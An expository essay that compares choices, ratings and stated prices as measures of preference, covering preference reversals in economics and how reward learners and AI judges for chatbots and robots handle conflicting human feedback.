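Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of purification, among others. Hausman replied that purified preferences need not exist inside anyone. Benjamin and colleagues quote a passage in which he describes them as an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the three critics acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

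*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is roughly how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can find a mismatch between the woman's choice and her prices without supposing that some part of her already knows the right answer, which seems to remove the need for an inner agent. But this doesn't settle whether she should revise her choice or her prices for the mug, because her answers would fit together equally well whichever she changed.

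The revision experiments avoid some of this criticism because the person herself does the revising. But an economist who relies on them has to accept what she says, even when she reviews her conflicting answers and keeps both.

### Reflection as another way of asking

If every way of asking affects the answer, asking people to reflect will affect it too. Benjamin and colleagues admit two flaws of this kind. Their screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, which hints that something is wrong. They also gave matching options the same letters, so students could make their answers consistent just by matching the letters.

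Students almost never changed answers that already agreed, but this only partly answers the objection, because their screens gave no such hint. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a stricter check, asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back. They also report that students seldom said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, and said so less often after revising (1%) than after declining to revise (3%). However, people who want to please an experimenter may not admit it.

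They raise a similar worry about Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. A simple rule can look attractive in the abstract when nobody has mentioned a reason to break it. The opposite rules show that people don't accept just any rule, but they are too unappealing to make anyone doubt the sensible ones.

Showing people two versions of a question together doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. Benjamin and colleagues discuss two studies in which some people read about a risky decision in terms of lives saved, some in terms of lives lost, and some in both. Those who read both took the risk at a rate between those of the other two groups. They may have seen the problem more clearly, or the two descriptions may have influenced them in opposite ways. A screen that shows bets H and L side by side is already much like a choice, and could make people more likely to stand by their choices than a screen that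 shows each bet next to its price.

These are reasons to design the question carefully and to try several versions of it, but reflection still has an advantage over the other response modes. The woman who has seen that her answers imply $7 is better than $12 knows something she didn't know when she gave them. If she revises the same way whatever the order and wording, her revised answer deserves more weight than her original choice or price.

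### Deferring to only some choices

Some economists and legal scholars would keep choice as the standard but follow only certain choices. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that regulators should presume in favour of respecting people's choices, provided those people are well enough informed and not too badly biased. Ferreira (2023), in *Which choices merit deference?*, compares three ways to identify the choices that count. One uses choices that stay the same across contexts, and another uses choices that people make for reasons. Ferreira prefers the third, which uses "confirmed choices", those that people say they would want themselves to repeat at the time a policy is evaluated.

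Ferreira's example is Norah, who picks an apple when she chooses a snack a week ahead but a Snickers bar on the day. Her choices depend on context, so the first method gives no verdict. Under the third, someone asks Norah which of the two choices she would now want to make again. This doesn't require an inner agent, and it allows her to confirm the Snickers. But her answer may depend on when she is asked, since she might confirm the apple after breakfast and the Snickers at five o'clock. Tying the question to the time of the evaluation makes the answer definite, but it doesn't show that she judges best at that time.

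Under a standard like this, the weight given to the woman's choice of H and to her higher price for L depends on the conditions under which she gave each response, not on whether it was a choice or a price. Those conditions include whether she understood the odds, had seen both bets or was in a hurry. A price she named after studying both bets could count for more than a choice she made in two seconds. Yet some conditions favour a particular response mode. Requiring people to see their options together will tend to favour choices, while requiring them to consider each option on its own, as they will live with it, will tend to favour ratings.

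Careful conditions also take time to provide. Benjamin and colleagues consider their own procedure, which took students about an hour each time, too long and complicated for ordinary financial advice. Such procedures don't always produce an answer, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more than a third of their conflicts unchanged, perhaps partly because they were tired. If the client confirms both her choice of H and her higher price for L, a trustee who has room for only one bet will have to decide on some other basis.

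## What can a reward learner find out from choices, ratings and prices?

A reward learner is a system that uses people's responses to infer a numerical score for each outcome, called a reward, and then acts to raise that score. Developers train chatbots this way. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, and paid annotators judge them. The developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Annotators might choose between responses, rate them or put a price on them. A trustee with two conflicting answers can fall back on her own judgement, but a reward learner has only a formula, which has to make up for whatever the annotators' answers leave out.

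### From answers to scores

The standard formula for learning from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

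Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If y leads y′ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picks y and 1.31 when she picks y′. For ratings and prices, developers usually minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, which statisticians call regression. In the table, σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a lead into a probability.

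| Signal | What the annotator supplies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | y is better than y′ | −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) |
| Rating | a score c for y | (r(y) − c)² |
| Price | a sum w that she would pay to get y instead of y′ | (r(y) − r(y′) − w)² |

The H and L bets show that a learner's estimate can depend on whether it uses choices or prices. In the 1990 study, people chose H in 74% of cases, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a lead of 1.05 for H. But they priced H higher in only 34% of cases. If they priced L higher in all the others, the same formula gives L a lead of 0.66. The lead of 1.05 also doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers H. It would be the same whether everyone leaned slightly towards H and picked it 74% of the time, or 74% of people were certain to pick H and the rest were certain to pick L.

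The formula also assumes that one score per response can explain people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this assumption fails, the fitted scores imply choice probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and all three pairs appear equally often. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal, so the reward learner treats a clear circular pattern as indifference.

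### Why comparisons became the standard

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people to choose between two short video clips at a time, and chatbot developers later adopted the same approach. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) write in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that researchers avoided asking for numbers because they feared that the numbers would be noisy and take mental effort to give, and that annotators would use the same scale differently.

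Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had already found some evidence that comparing is easier. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, they gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, 100 people either gave every item a number or looked at items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups.

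| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
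| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People evidently don't compare two items by first scoring each in their heads. If they did, scores should do at least as well as comparisons, since anyone can turn scores into an order but not the reverse. Comparing had only a small advantage in the last two tasks, which are the most like judging a chatbot. These tasks have no right answers, so "error" means how often people disagreed with one another.

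A comparison may contain fewer mistakes than a score, but it also contains less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects balance. Suppose people give n answers about d items, and the noise in a score has standard deviation σ_c. The best possible method then has an average squared error per item of:

d × σ_c² / n

For comparisons with noise σ_o, the error lies between two multiples of d × σ_o² / n. More answers therefore reduce the error at the same rate with either method, and comparing gives a smaller error if its noise is low enough. The theorem doesn't locate the threshold precisely, because the two multiples are far apart. Comparing is guaranteed to give a smaller error only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, but it may do so even when σ_o is well above that level. People also compare faster than they score, so a fixed budget covers more comparisons.

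A reward learner's error also depends on which pairs people compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that if people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, doubling the number of items can multiply the total error by at least eight. If they compare all pairs equally often, doubling the number of items multiplies the error by about four.

Shah and colleagues advise anyone choosing between the two methods to try both on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. This is sensible for distances between cities, but a developer who wants to know which of two poems people like better has no items with known answers.

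### What a list of wins leaves out

Comparisons show which of two responses is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum argue that a developer needs to know both, because training that improves some responses makes others worse, and someone has to decide which improvements are worth having. In one training run they followed, the loss on 27% of prompts ended higher than it started.

Their main example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better responses to the other two, each improvement worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall, because B's improvements add up to only 0.4.

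Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons of this kind. For example, one developer might run a medical helpline and another a copy-editing service. Both prefer a correct diagnosis to a wrong one and a tidy paragraph to a clumsy one, so they label every pair of responses the same way. Each can use either a model that is better at diagnosis or one that writes better paragraphs. The helpline needs the first and the copy-editing service needs the second. Because their labels are identical, any method that relies on the labels alone must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. More labels won't help, since the developers agree on all of them.

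Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem, because it infers the size of a difference from how often people choose one response over another, and frequency is a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would give both improvements about the same lead. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

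The proof is sound, but it covers only choices between two responses to the same prompt. A developer could also ask people to choose between packages, such as one corrected diagnosis or two tidier paragraphs. The choices would then differ between the helpline and the copy-editing service. Economists similarly use choices between gambles to work out how much more someone values one prize than another. So the usual comparisons are too narrow to reveal how much people care, but other kinds of choices may reveal it.

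Choices may also come with clues about strength of preference that developers usually ignore. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by how quickly people made them, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks only comparisons made in similar conditions, such as those by the same annotator, because some people are generally slower than others. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the standard Bradley-Terry model. For language models, the paper used agreement between annotators as the sign of strength instead. Real response times would be harder to interpret, because a long answer takes longer to read however good it is.

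### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prefer to ask annotators for a price. The annotator picks the better of two responses and states the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to score the responses so that the difference between their scores predicts that amount. They prove that with enough data this method always leads to the best available model, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator. An improvement she would pay $5 for then counts as much as five improvements she would pay $1 each for.

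This assumption is reasonable for small sums, but less so across people, because $5 may mean little to one annotator and a lot to another. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, so that everyone's prices vary by the same amount. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much annotators care about response quality.

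Prices of this kind avoid some of the problems with pricing bets. The annotator sees both responses and has already picked one, so her price measures how strongly she prefers it and can't contradict her choice. Scale compatibility should also matter less, since the responses have no dollar prizes to draw her attention. But nobody buys chatbot responses one at a time, and people's prices are easier to bias when they have no market to consult.

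Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 of these judgements, and they said that adding a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. Some prices were given in multiples of a reference improvement instead of dollars. The prices seem to reflect how much better the preferred response was. One price was high, at 6.34, and there the worse response to a question about data structures was just an error message. Another was low, at 0.13, and there both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal.

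To test whether prices help, Whitfill and Slocum had annotators judge two models that differed on only three prompts. The annotators chose and priced the better response to each prompt, and then chose between the two models as a whole. A method that learned from the prices selected the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a standard method that learned from the choices. The methods selected different models in 48 cases. Only the price method was right in 32 of these, and only the choice method in four. Both counted as right in the other 12 because the annotator liked the two models equally.

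This is good evidence that information about the strength of people's preferences helps to predict which model they will choose. It is weaker evidence for prices in particular, because Whitfill and Slocum didn't test them against anything simpler, such as asking whether a response is "slightly better" or "much better". The prices were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

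The larger difficulty is that the annotator's own choice between the two models decided which method was right. The test therefore shows that people's prices for individual responses help to predict which model they choose. Even that result may partly reflect a wish to be consistent, since someone who has just put a high price on a response has a reason to choose the model that wrote it. As with the snacks, a test scored by choices can't show that prices are a better guide than choices to what people want.

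Whitfill and Slocum also trained one small language model on the full set of real prices and another on the choices. The two models favoured the response that people preferred about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of cases. The price-trained model led by 56.7% to 52.8% when pairs with a higher price counted for more, although this test gives an advantage to a model trained on prices. It also led by 49.0% to 46.0% when Claude, an AI model, judged how important each pair was, and it won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4 on a separate benchmark, compared with 3.8% for the choice-trained model. It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is roughly what we would expect if it gives up small improvements to get large ones.

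### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

If ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses nearly always agreed, developers could use whichever was cheaper. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the most alarming rate of disagreement. The study collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, and separately asked which of two responses was better or whether they were equal. The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 cases judged by people and in 59.4% of about 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. If either verdict had been picked at random from the three options, the two would have disagreed 67% of the time.

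However, most of these disagreements could have arisen without anyone reversing a preference. For example, Bansal and colleagues counted a conflict if someone rated both responses 6 and then preferred one, but that preference may have been too small to show up on a seven-point scale. People also often disagreed with each other when they used the same method. On comparisons, one annotator matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even though an "equal" from just one side counted as half a match. The responses that received conflicting answers tended to be close in quality.

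Some of the conflict seemed to come from the method. Annotators gave higher ratings to responses that packed in more information, but favoured accuracy when they compared two responses. The method also affected which system appeared to be better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparing them, the system trained on comparisons improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the system trained on comparisons improved by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore mistake agreement with that feedback for quality.

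*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much less conflict between ratings and choices. Annotators rated the helpfulness of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The difference in ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparing mostly added detail that the ratings had missed.

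The annotators gave their ratings just before they chose, which probably made their ratings and choices more consistent. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, so the correlation describes filtered averages. The 58% figure includes every tie and mistake. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often one person reverses her preference.

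Wang and colleagues used the same data to compare reward models on RewardBench, a test in which the reward model must give the better of two responses a higher score. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, and a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on choices scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight raised the Bradley-Terry model's score to 92.7. Training the ratings model further on these weighted choices raised its score to 93.7. The differences are small, but ratings did at least as well as choices on a test made up entirely of pairs.

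In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people in the United States either read or listen to pairs of chatbot responses, rate each response on a slider from 1 to 100, and then choose one or declare a tie. Among people who read the responses, the two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points when they picked a winner and 3.3 when they declared a tie. For listeners, the averages were 27.9 and 3.9. People clearly tended to declare a tie when their ratings were nearly equal, but these averages measure only the size of the gap, so they don't rule out people choosing the response they had rated lower.

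Listeners needed a smaller difference in ratings than readers did before they would pick a winner. A developer who converts ratings into choices with one fixed cut-off, such as 25 points, would therefore count too many ties among listeners. The average ratings of readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Part of this disagreement must be noise in close cases, but it suggests that whether people read or hear a response can matter as much as how they express their opinion of it.

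### AI judges that contradict their own scores

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the responses. These AI judgments can also conflict. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that score one response lower than another but pick it when comparing the two directly, and judges that pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small and now outdated OpenAI models. When the models scored each response separately, the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet both models picked winners when they had to compare the same responses, and on many questions with nearly equal scores, they changed their verdict when asked again. A forced choice can evidently produce a definite answer even when the preference is weak or absent.

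*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) still gives a reason to favour comparisons. The judge, GPT-5, used so few different scores that 67% of pairs tied, and the highest-scoring response to a prompt tied with at least one other 99% of the time. When the researchers asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly, its verdicts revealed differences that were not visible in its scores, even though it could declare a tie. The two results are compatible because breaking a tie adds information if the judge would make the same choice again and other evidence supports it, but otherwise adds noise.

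Contradictory judgments of responses close in quality may do little harm if the aim is to rank systems. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering the right ranking. The contradictions matter more when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several good responses, because the close comparisons then decide the result.

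### Rating robots one clip at a time

A choice between two bad options doesn't show that both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to rate single video clips of simulated robots, for example as "bad" or "good". Their reward model adds up the predicted reward over a clip and uses the total to estimate the clip's rating. They set the boundaries between ratings so that the model gives each rating to as many clips as the person did, which allows for some raters being harsher than others.

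White and colleagues tested this with 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from choices, or better. Participants found rating less demanding but liked the two methods equally. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute and made 8.7 choices, which the researchers count in favour of ratings. But each choice involved two clips, so people got through about 17 clips a minute when choosing and 14 when rating. Each task also had only six or seven participants, and the advantage of ratings was most consistent when the researchers looked only at the three most successful participants in each of two tasks.

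Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue that this method infers too much from a rating, because it pulls the total for every "good" clip towards the middle of the "good" range, although some good clips may be much better than others. Their own method, R4, takes one clip from each class and penalises the reward model only for ranking them wrongly. They prove that if people rate without mistakes, the raters' true reward function always satisfies R4 perfectly, which isn't generally true of the earlier method. R4 treats ratings as evidence about order, much as Bradley-Terry treats choices, and assumes nothing about the distance from "bad" to "good".

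With simulated feedback on six tasks, R4 learned significantly faster on three tasks than three comparison methods and the earlier rating method, and reached a higher final score on four. But a computer generated both the ratings and the choices from the task's true score, so the two could never seriously conflict. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, in which R4 again did better than the earlier rating method. The participants used from four to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true score. None of them made comparisons, so the study can't show whether people teach a robot better by rating or by choosing. The main evidence on that is still the experiment with 20 people.

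## Which signal should a reward learner follow when they conflict?

Simulated robots learned about as well from ratings as from choices, so their developers could have used the cheaper method. But developers can't decide on cost alone when people's ratings and choices favour opposite options, because the reward learner will act on a score that ranks one option first. They can respond to this conflict in four main ways.

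| Policy | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow choice | choosing distorts people's answers less than rating or pricing | when choosing itself changes how people weigh the options |
| Pool all the answers | one hidden reward lies behind every answer, and developers know how each method distorts it | when nobody knows the distortions |
| Let a later judgement govern | people judge better after reflection or experience | when memory or wording misleads them |
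| Ask again or abstain | a conflict means that the person has no settled preference | when the conflict persists and someone has to act |

### Following choice

A developer who trusts choices can train on them alone. One argument for doing so comes from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which proves that comparisons narrow down a hidden reward more than demonstrations of what a robot should do or corrections of what it did. A person can compare any two courses of action, while a demonstration only shows that one course is at least as good as the others from the same starting point. But the proof assumes that one reward explains all the answers, so it doesn't apply when the answers conflict.

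A learner that follows choices also has to know what those choices are about. Developers usually assume that people comparing clips of a robot prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using a game in which a van makes a delivery. Each move costs $1 or $2, a coin is worth $1, the delivery earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. The researchers taught people these values and so knew what reward the choices should reflect.

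Suppose one clip shows the van driving three squares towards its destination, at a cost of $3. Another shows it driving three squares the wrong way and picking up a coin, at a net cost of $2. The second clip has the higher total, but the first leaves the van better placed. Knox and colleagues therefore proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play:

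regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

V is the most the van could still earn from a given position. In 1,812 choices by 50 people, the regret model predicted the answers better than the standard model, which uses total reward. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the standard model about 54%. Neither model predicts very well, but the difference can matter a lot for what a robot learns.

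A robot trained to maximize its points will hurry to a goal if it loses 1 point for every step until it gets there. If someone adds 2 points to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead, so it will stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Choices between clips of equal length can't distinguish between these rewards if they are based on total points, because the change raises both totals by the same amount.

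People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compared three wordings in the same game, with nine people answering each. One group chose the path they preferred, another the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third the path that reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the path with the higher total, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Training people to judge clips by total reward or by regret worked better, at least when they then judged clips from the same game.

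Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a useful tool, because developers can get people to answer in the way their formula assumes. It also makes "follow choice" an incomplete instruction, because two developers could both follow it, ask different questions about the same clips and train robots that behave differently.

### Pooling the answers

A learner could treat choices, ratings and prices all as evidence about the same hidden reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out how to do this for many kinds of behaviour. They treat each response as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. When someone switches off a robot she could have left running, for example, the learner can infer that she preferred the robot stopping to whatever it was about to do.

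If C is the set of options and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability that a person picks c is:

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Stated prices can also fit the scheme, because naming a price is a choice when a random offer decides whether the person sells the bet.

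The learner combines several answers by multiplying their probabilities and looking for the reward that makes the product largest. This is valid if the answers are independent given the reward. It works well when the errors are random, but preference reversals mostly go in one direction.

The 1990 experiment shows what happens then. People chose H 74% of the time and priced it higher 34% of the time. Let d be H's lead over L in the hidden reward, let b be a bias in pricing, and let s be the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a lead into a probability. If choice is unbiased:

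- P(choose H) = s(d) = 0.74, so d = 1.05.
- P(price H higher) = s(d + b) = 0.34, so d + b = −0.66 and b = −1.71.

A developer who thinks prices are unbiased can move b from the second line to the first. This gives d = −0.66 and b = 1.71, which fits the data just as well and puts L ahead.

| Where the developer puts the bias | H's lead, d | Fit to the two percentages |
|---|---|---|
| In prices | 1.05 | exact |
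| In choices | −0.66 | exact |
| Half in each | 0.19 | exact |
| Nowhere | 0.16 | poor |

In the last row, the learner pools the answers with equal weight. It estimates that people favour H 54% of the time, which is close to indifference and matches neither their choices nor their stated prices.

Asking more people about the same pair won't help, because three of the rows already fit perfectly. More pairs of bets won't be enough either. If pricing makes people give prizes more weight than choosing does, the data can show how much more, but not which weight is right. The developer has to decide that before the learner starts, and the decision determines which bet ranks higher.

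A learner that estimates how reliable each method is can still follow the more biased one. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each kind of answer, but with no bias term, a positive β can't turn a lead for H into a majority for L. The best fit therefore follows the choices and sets β for prices to zero, which treats them as coin tosses. It does this only because 74% is further from an even split than 34% is. If only 60% of people had chosen H, the same procedure would have followed their prices and ignored their choices. A method can produce a large majority because it is accurate or because it has a strong bias, and this procedure doesn't separate these two causes.

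The independence assumption is doubtful too. If the difference in value between H and L were the same for everyone and errors were independent, people should choose L but put a higher price on H in about 9% of answers. Tversky and colleagues found 4%. The simplest explanation is that some people like H more than others do, which a model with one reward for everyone leaves out.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested pooling on a larger scale. The researchers generated six kinds of feedback for simulated robots and vehicles: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and descriptions generally did best. Averaging the six reward models, one trained on each kind of feedback, matched the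 best single kind for one robot but did no better than the average kind for another.

This is good evidence that comparisons have no general advantage when a computer gives the answers. It is much weaker evidence about people, because Metz and colleagues derived all the feedback from the task's known reward and added random noise. They did not simulate a person who reliably chooses H but prices L higher, and pooling had mixed results even without that conflict.

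Pooling would be easier to defend if developers could measure the biases separately. The ski-trip experiment suggests they could do this by giving people known values, measuring how their choices, ratings and matches distort those values, and correcting later answers accordingly. The correction would be right only if people made the same errors when judging by their own values. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

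### Letting a later judgement govern

Websites that recommend posts and videos have for years relied on a form of choice as their signal. They record what people click on, watch and reply to, and show them more of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a site to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she wants more, but she may be hoping he will take the bowl away.

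In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control of each user. After each post, system 1 may make her continue to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. Suppose she wants ten posts on average, each worth 0.5 more to her than whatever else she could be doing, and each post after she has had enough leaves her 1 worse off. If p is the chance that a post tempts her to continue, she sees p / (1 − p) unwanted posts on average. At p = 0.5 that is one post, so she sees 11 in all and is 4 better off overall.

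Suppose the site makes its posts more tempting and p rises to 0.8. She sees four unwanted posts, for a total of 14, and her benefit falls to 1. Alternatively, the site could find material that holds her interest for 13 posts instead of ten. She would again see 14 posts, but her benefit would rise to 5.5. A site that measures only the length of her visit can't tell these changes apart. If p reaches 0.9, she can expect to lose by visiting, so she stops. Her visits would therefore get longer as p rose, and then end.

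In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which they acknowledge is an assumption. It seems right for the crisps, but less obviously right for a man who says in a survey that he wants more foreign news and then watches football every evening. He may lack willpower, or he may enjoy football and have given the answer that sounded better.

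In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how far such signals diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set held the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it selected by predicting whether the user would reply, share or linger. The other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

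Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks their tweets. Yet users in Milli and colleagues' study did not prefer the political tweets it picked to those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). A third feed, which the researchers built from the tweets users said they valued most, was less angry and less hostile. But it may also have shown people more of the views they already held, and we can't tell from their ratings whether that is good for them.

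This gives more reason to distrust clicks and lingering than to distrust choice. Users had also chosen which accounts to follow, and the chronological set reflected those choices. An annotator who has read two responses and picked one is more like someone deciding whom to follow than someone who can't stop scrolling.

Another way to get a later judgement is to wait until people know how things turned out. If a shopping chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature she needs, she may rate the conversation highly and discover the next day that the feature is missing. A learner trained on her first rating is rewarded for raising her hopes. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes foresight value, which depends on what a person expects to happen, from hindsight value, which depends on what does happen. Its method simulates the consequences of an answer and shows them to people before they rate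 it. The paper also gives a theoretical analysis in which such feedback generally reduces the gap between what the system optimises for and what benefits the user.

Hindsight corrects mistaken predictions if the simulation is accurate, but it doesn't correct mistaken memories. The students who put their hands in cold water judged the longer trial less unpleasant after going through both, so a learner that followed their hindsight ratings would prolong the pain.

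Hindsight is also hard to use for gambles. Someone who plays L will lose 33 times in 36 and may then say she regrets the bet, but her regret is about the result of one play. To judge the bet, the learner has to average her ratings over many simulated plays. Those ratings must then reflect how many times better a win of $100 is than a win of $10, which a ten-point scale may not be able to show.

The alternative for H and L is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. The experiments on reflection suggest that a revised answer deserves extra weight if it stays the same when the order and wording change. A developer can check this with a few hundred annotators, but can't do so for every pair of chatbot responses.

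### Asking again or abstaining

All three policies so far assume that there is a preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often answer without having one. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

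These are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. In one dataset, a fifth of people's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. In the other, 17% of people's harmfulness scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent annotators from the harm data, the majority's verdict reversed on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out. However, someone who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent, so ratings bunched at the top of the scale may explain part of this difference. The new verdicts may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

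Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not deal with all this, because the causes need different remedies. They advise developers to drop answers from people with no view, reword questions that people misread and keep differences that reflect people's values. This is sensible, but the causes are hard to tell apart. The researchers decided whether an annotator had no view partly by considering whether the text gave anyone a reason to have one.

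Both datasets consist of scores, so they show that ratings are unstable but not that choices are steadier. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that choices are unstable too. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

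We would expect a repeat rate of 68% if people picked their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is only a rough guide, because people could also answer that the responses were about the same. The study is too small to give a precise rate, and its tasks differ too much from the rating tasks to show which method is steadier. To test that, the same people would have to rate and compare the same responses twice.

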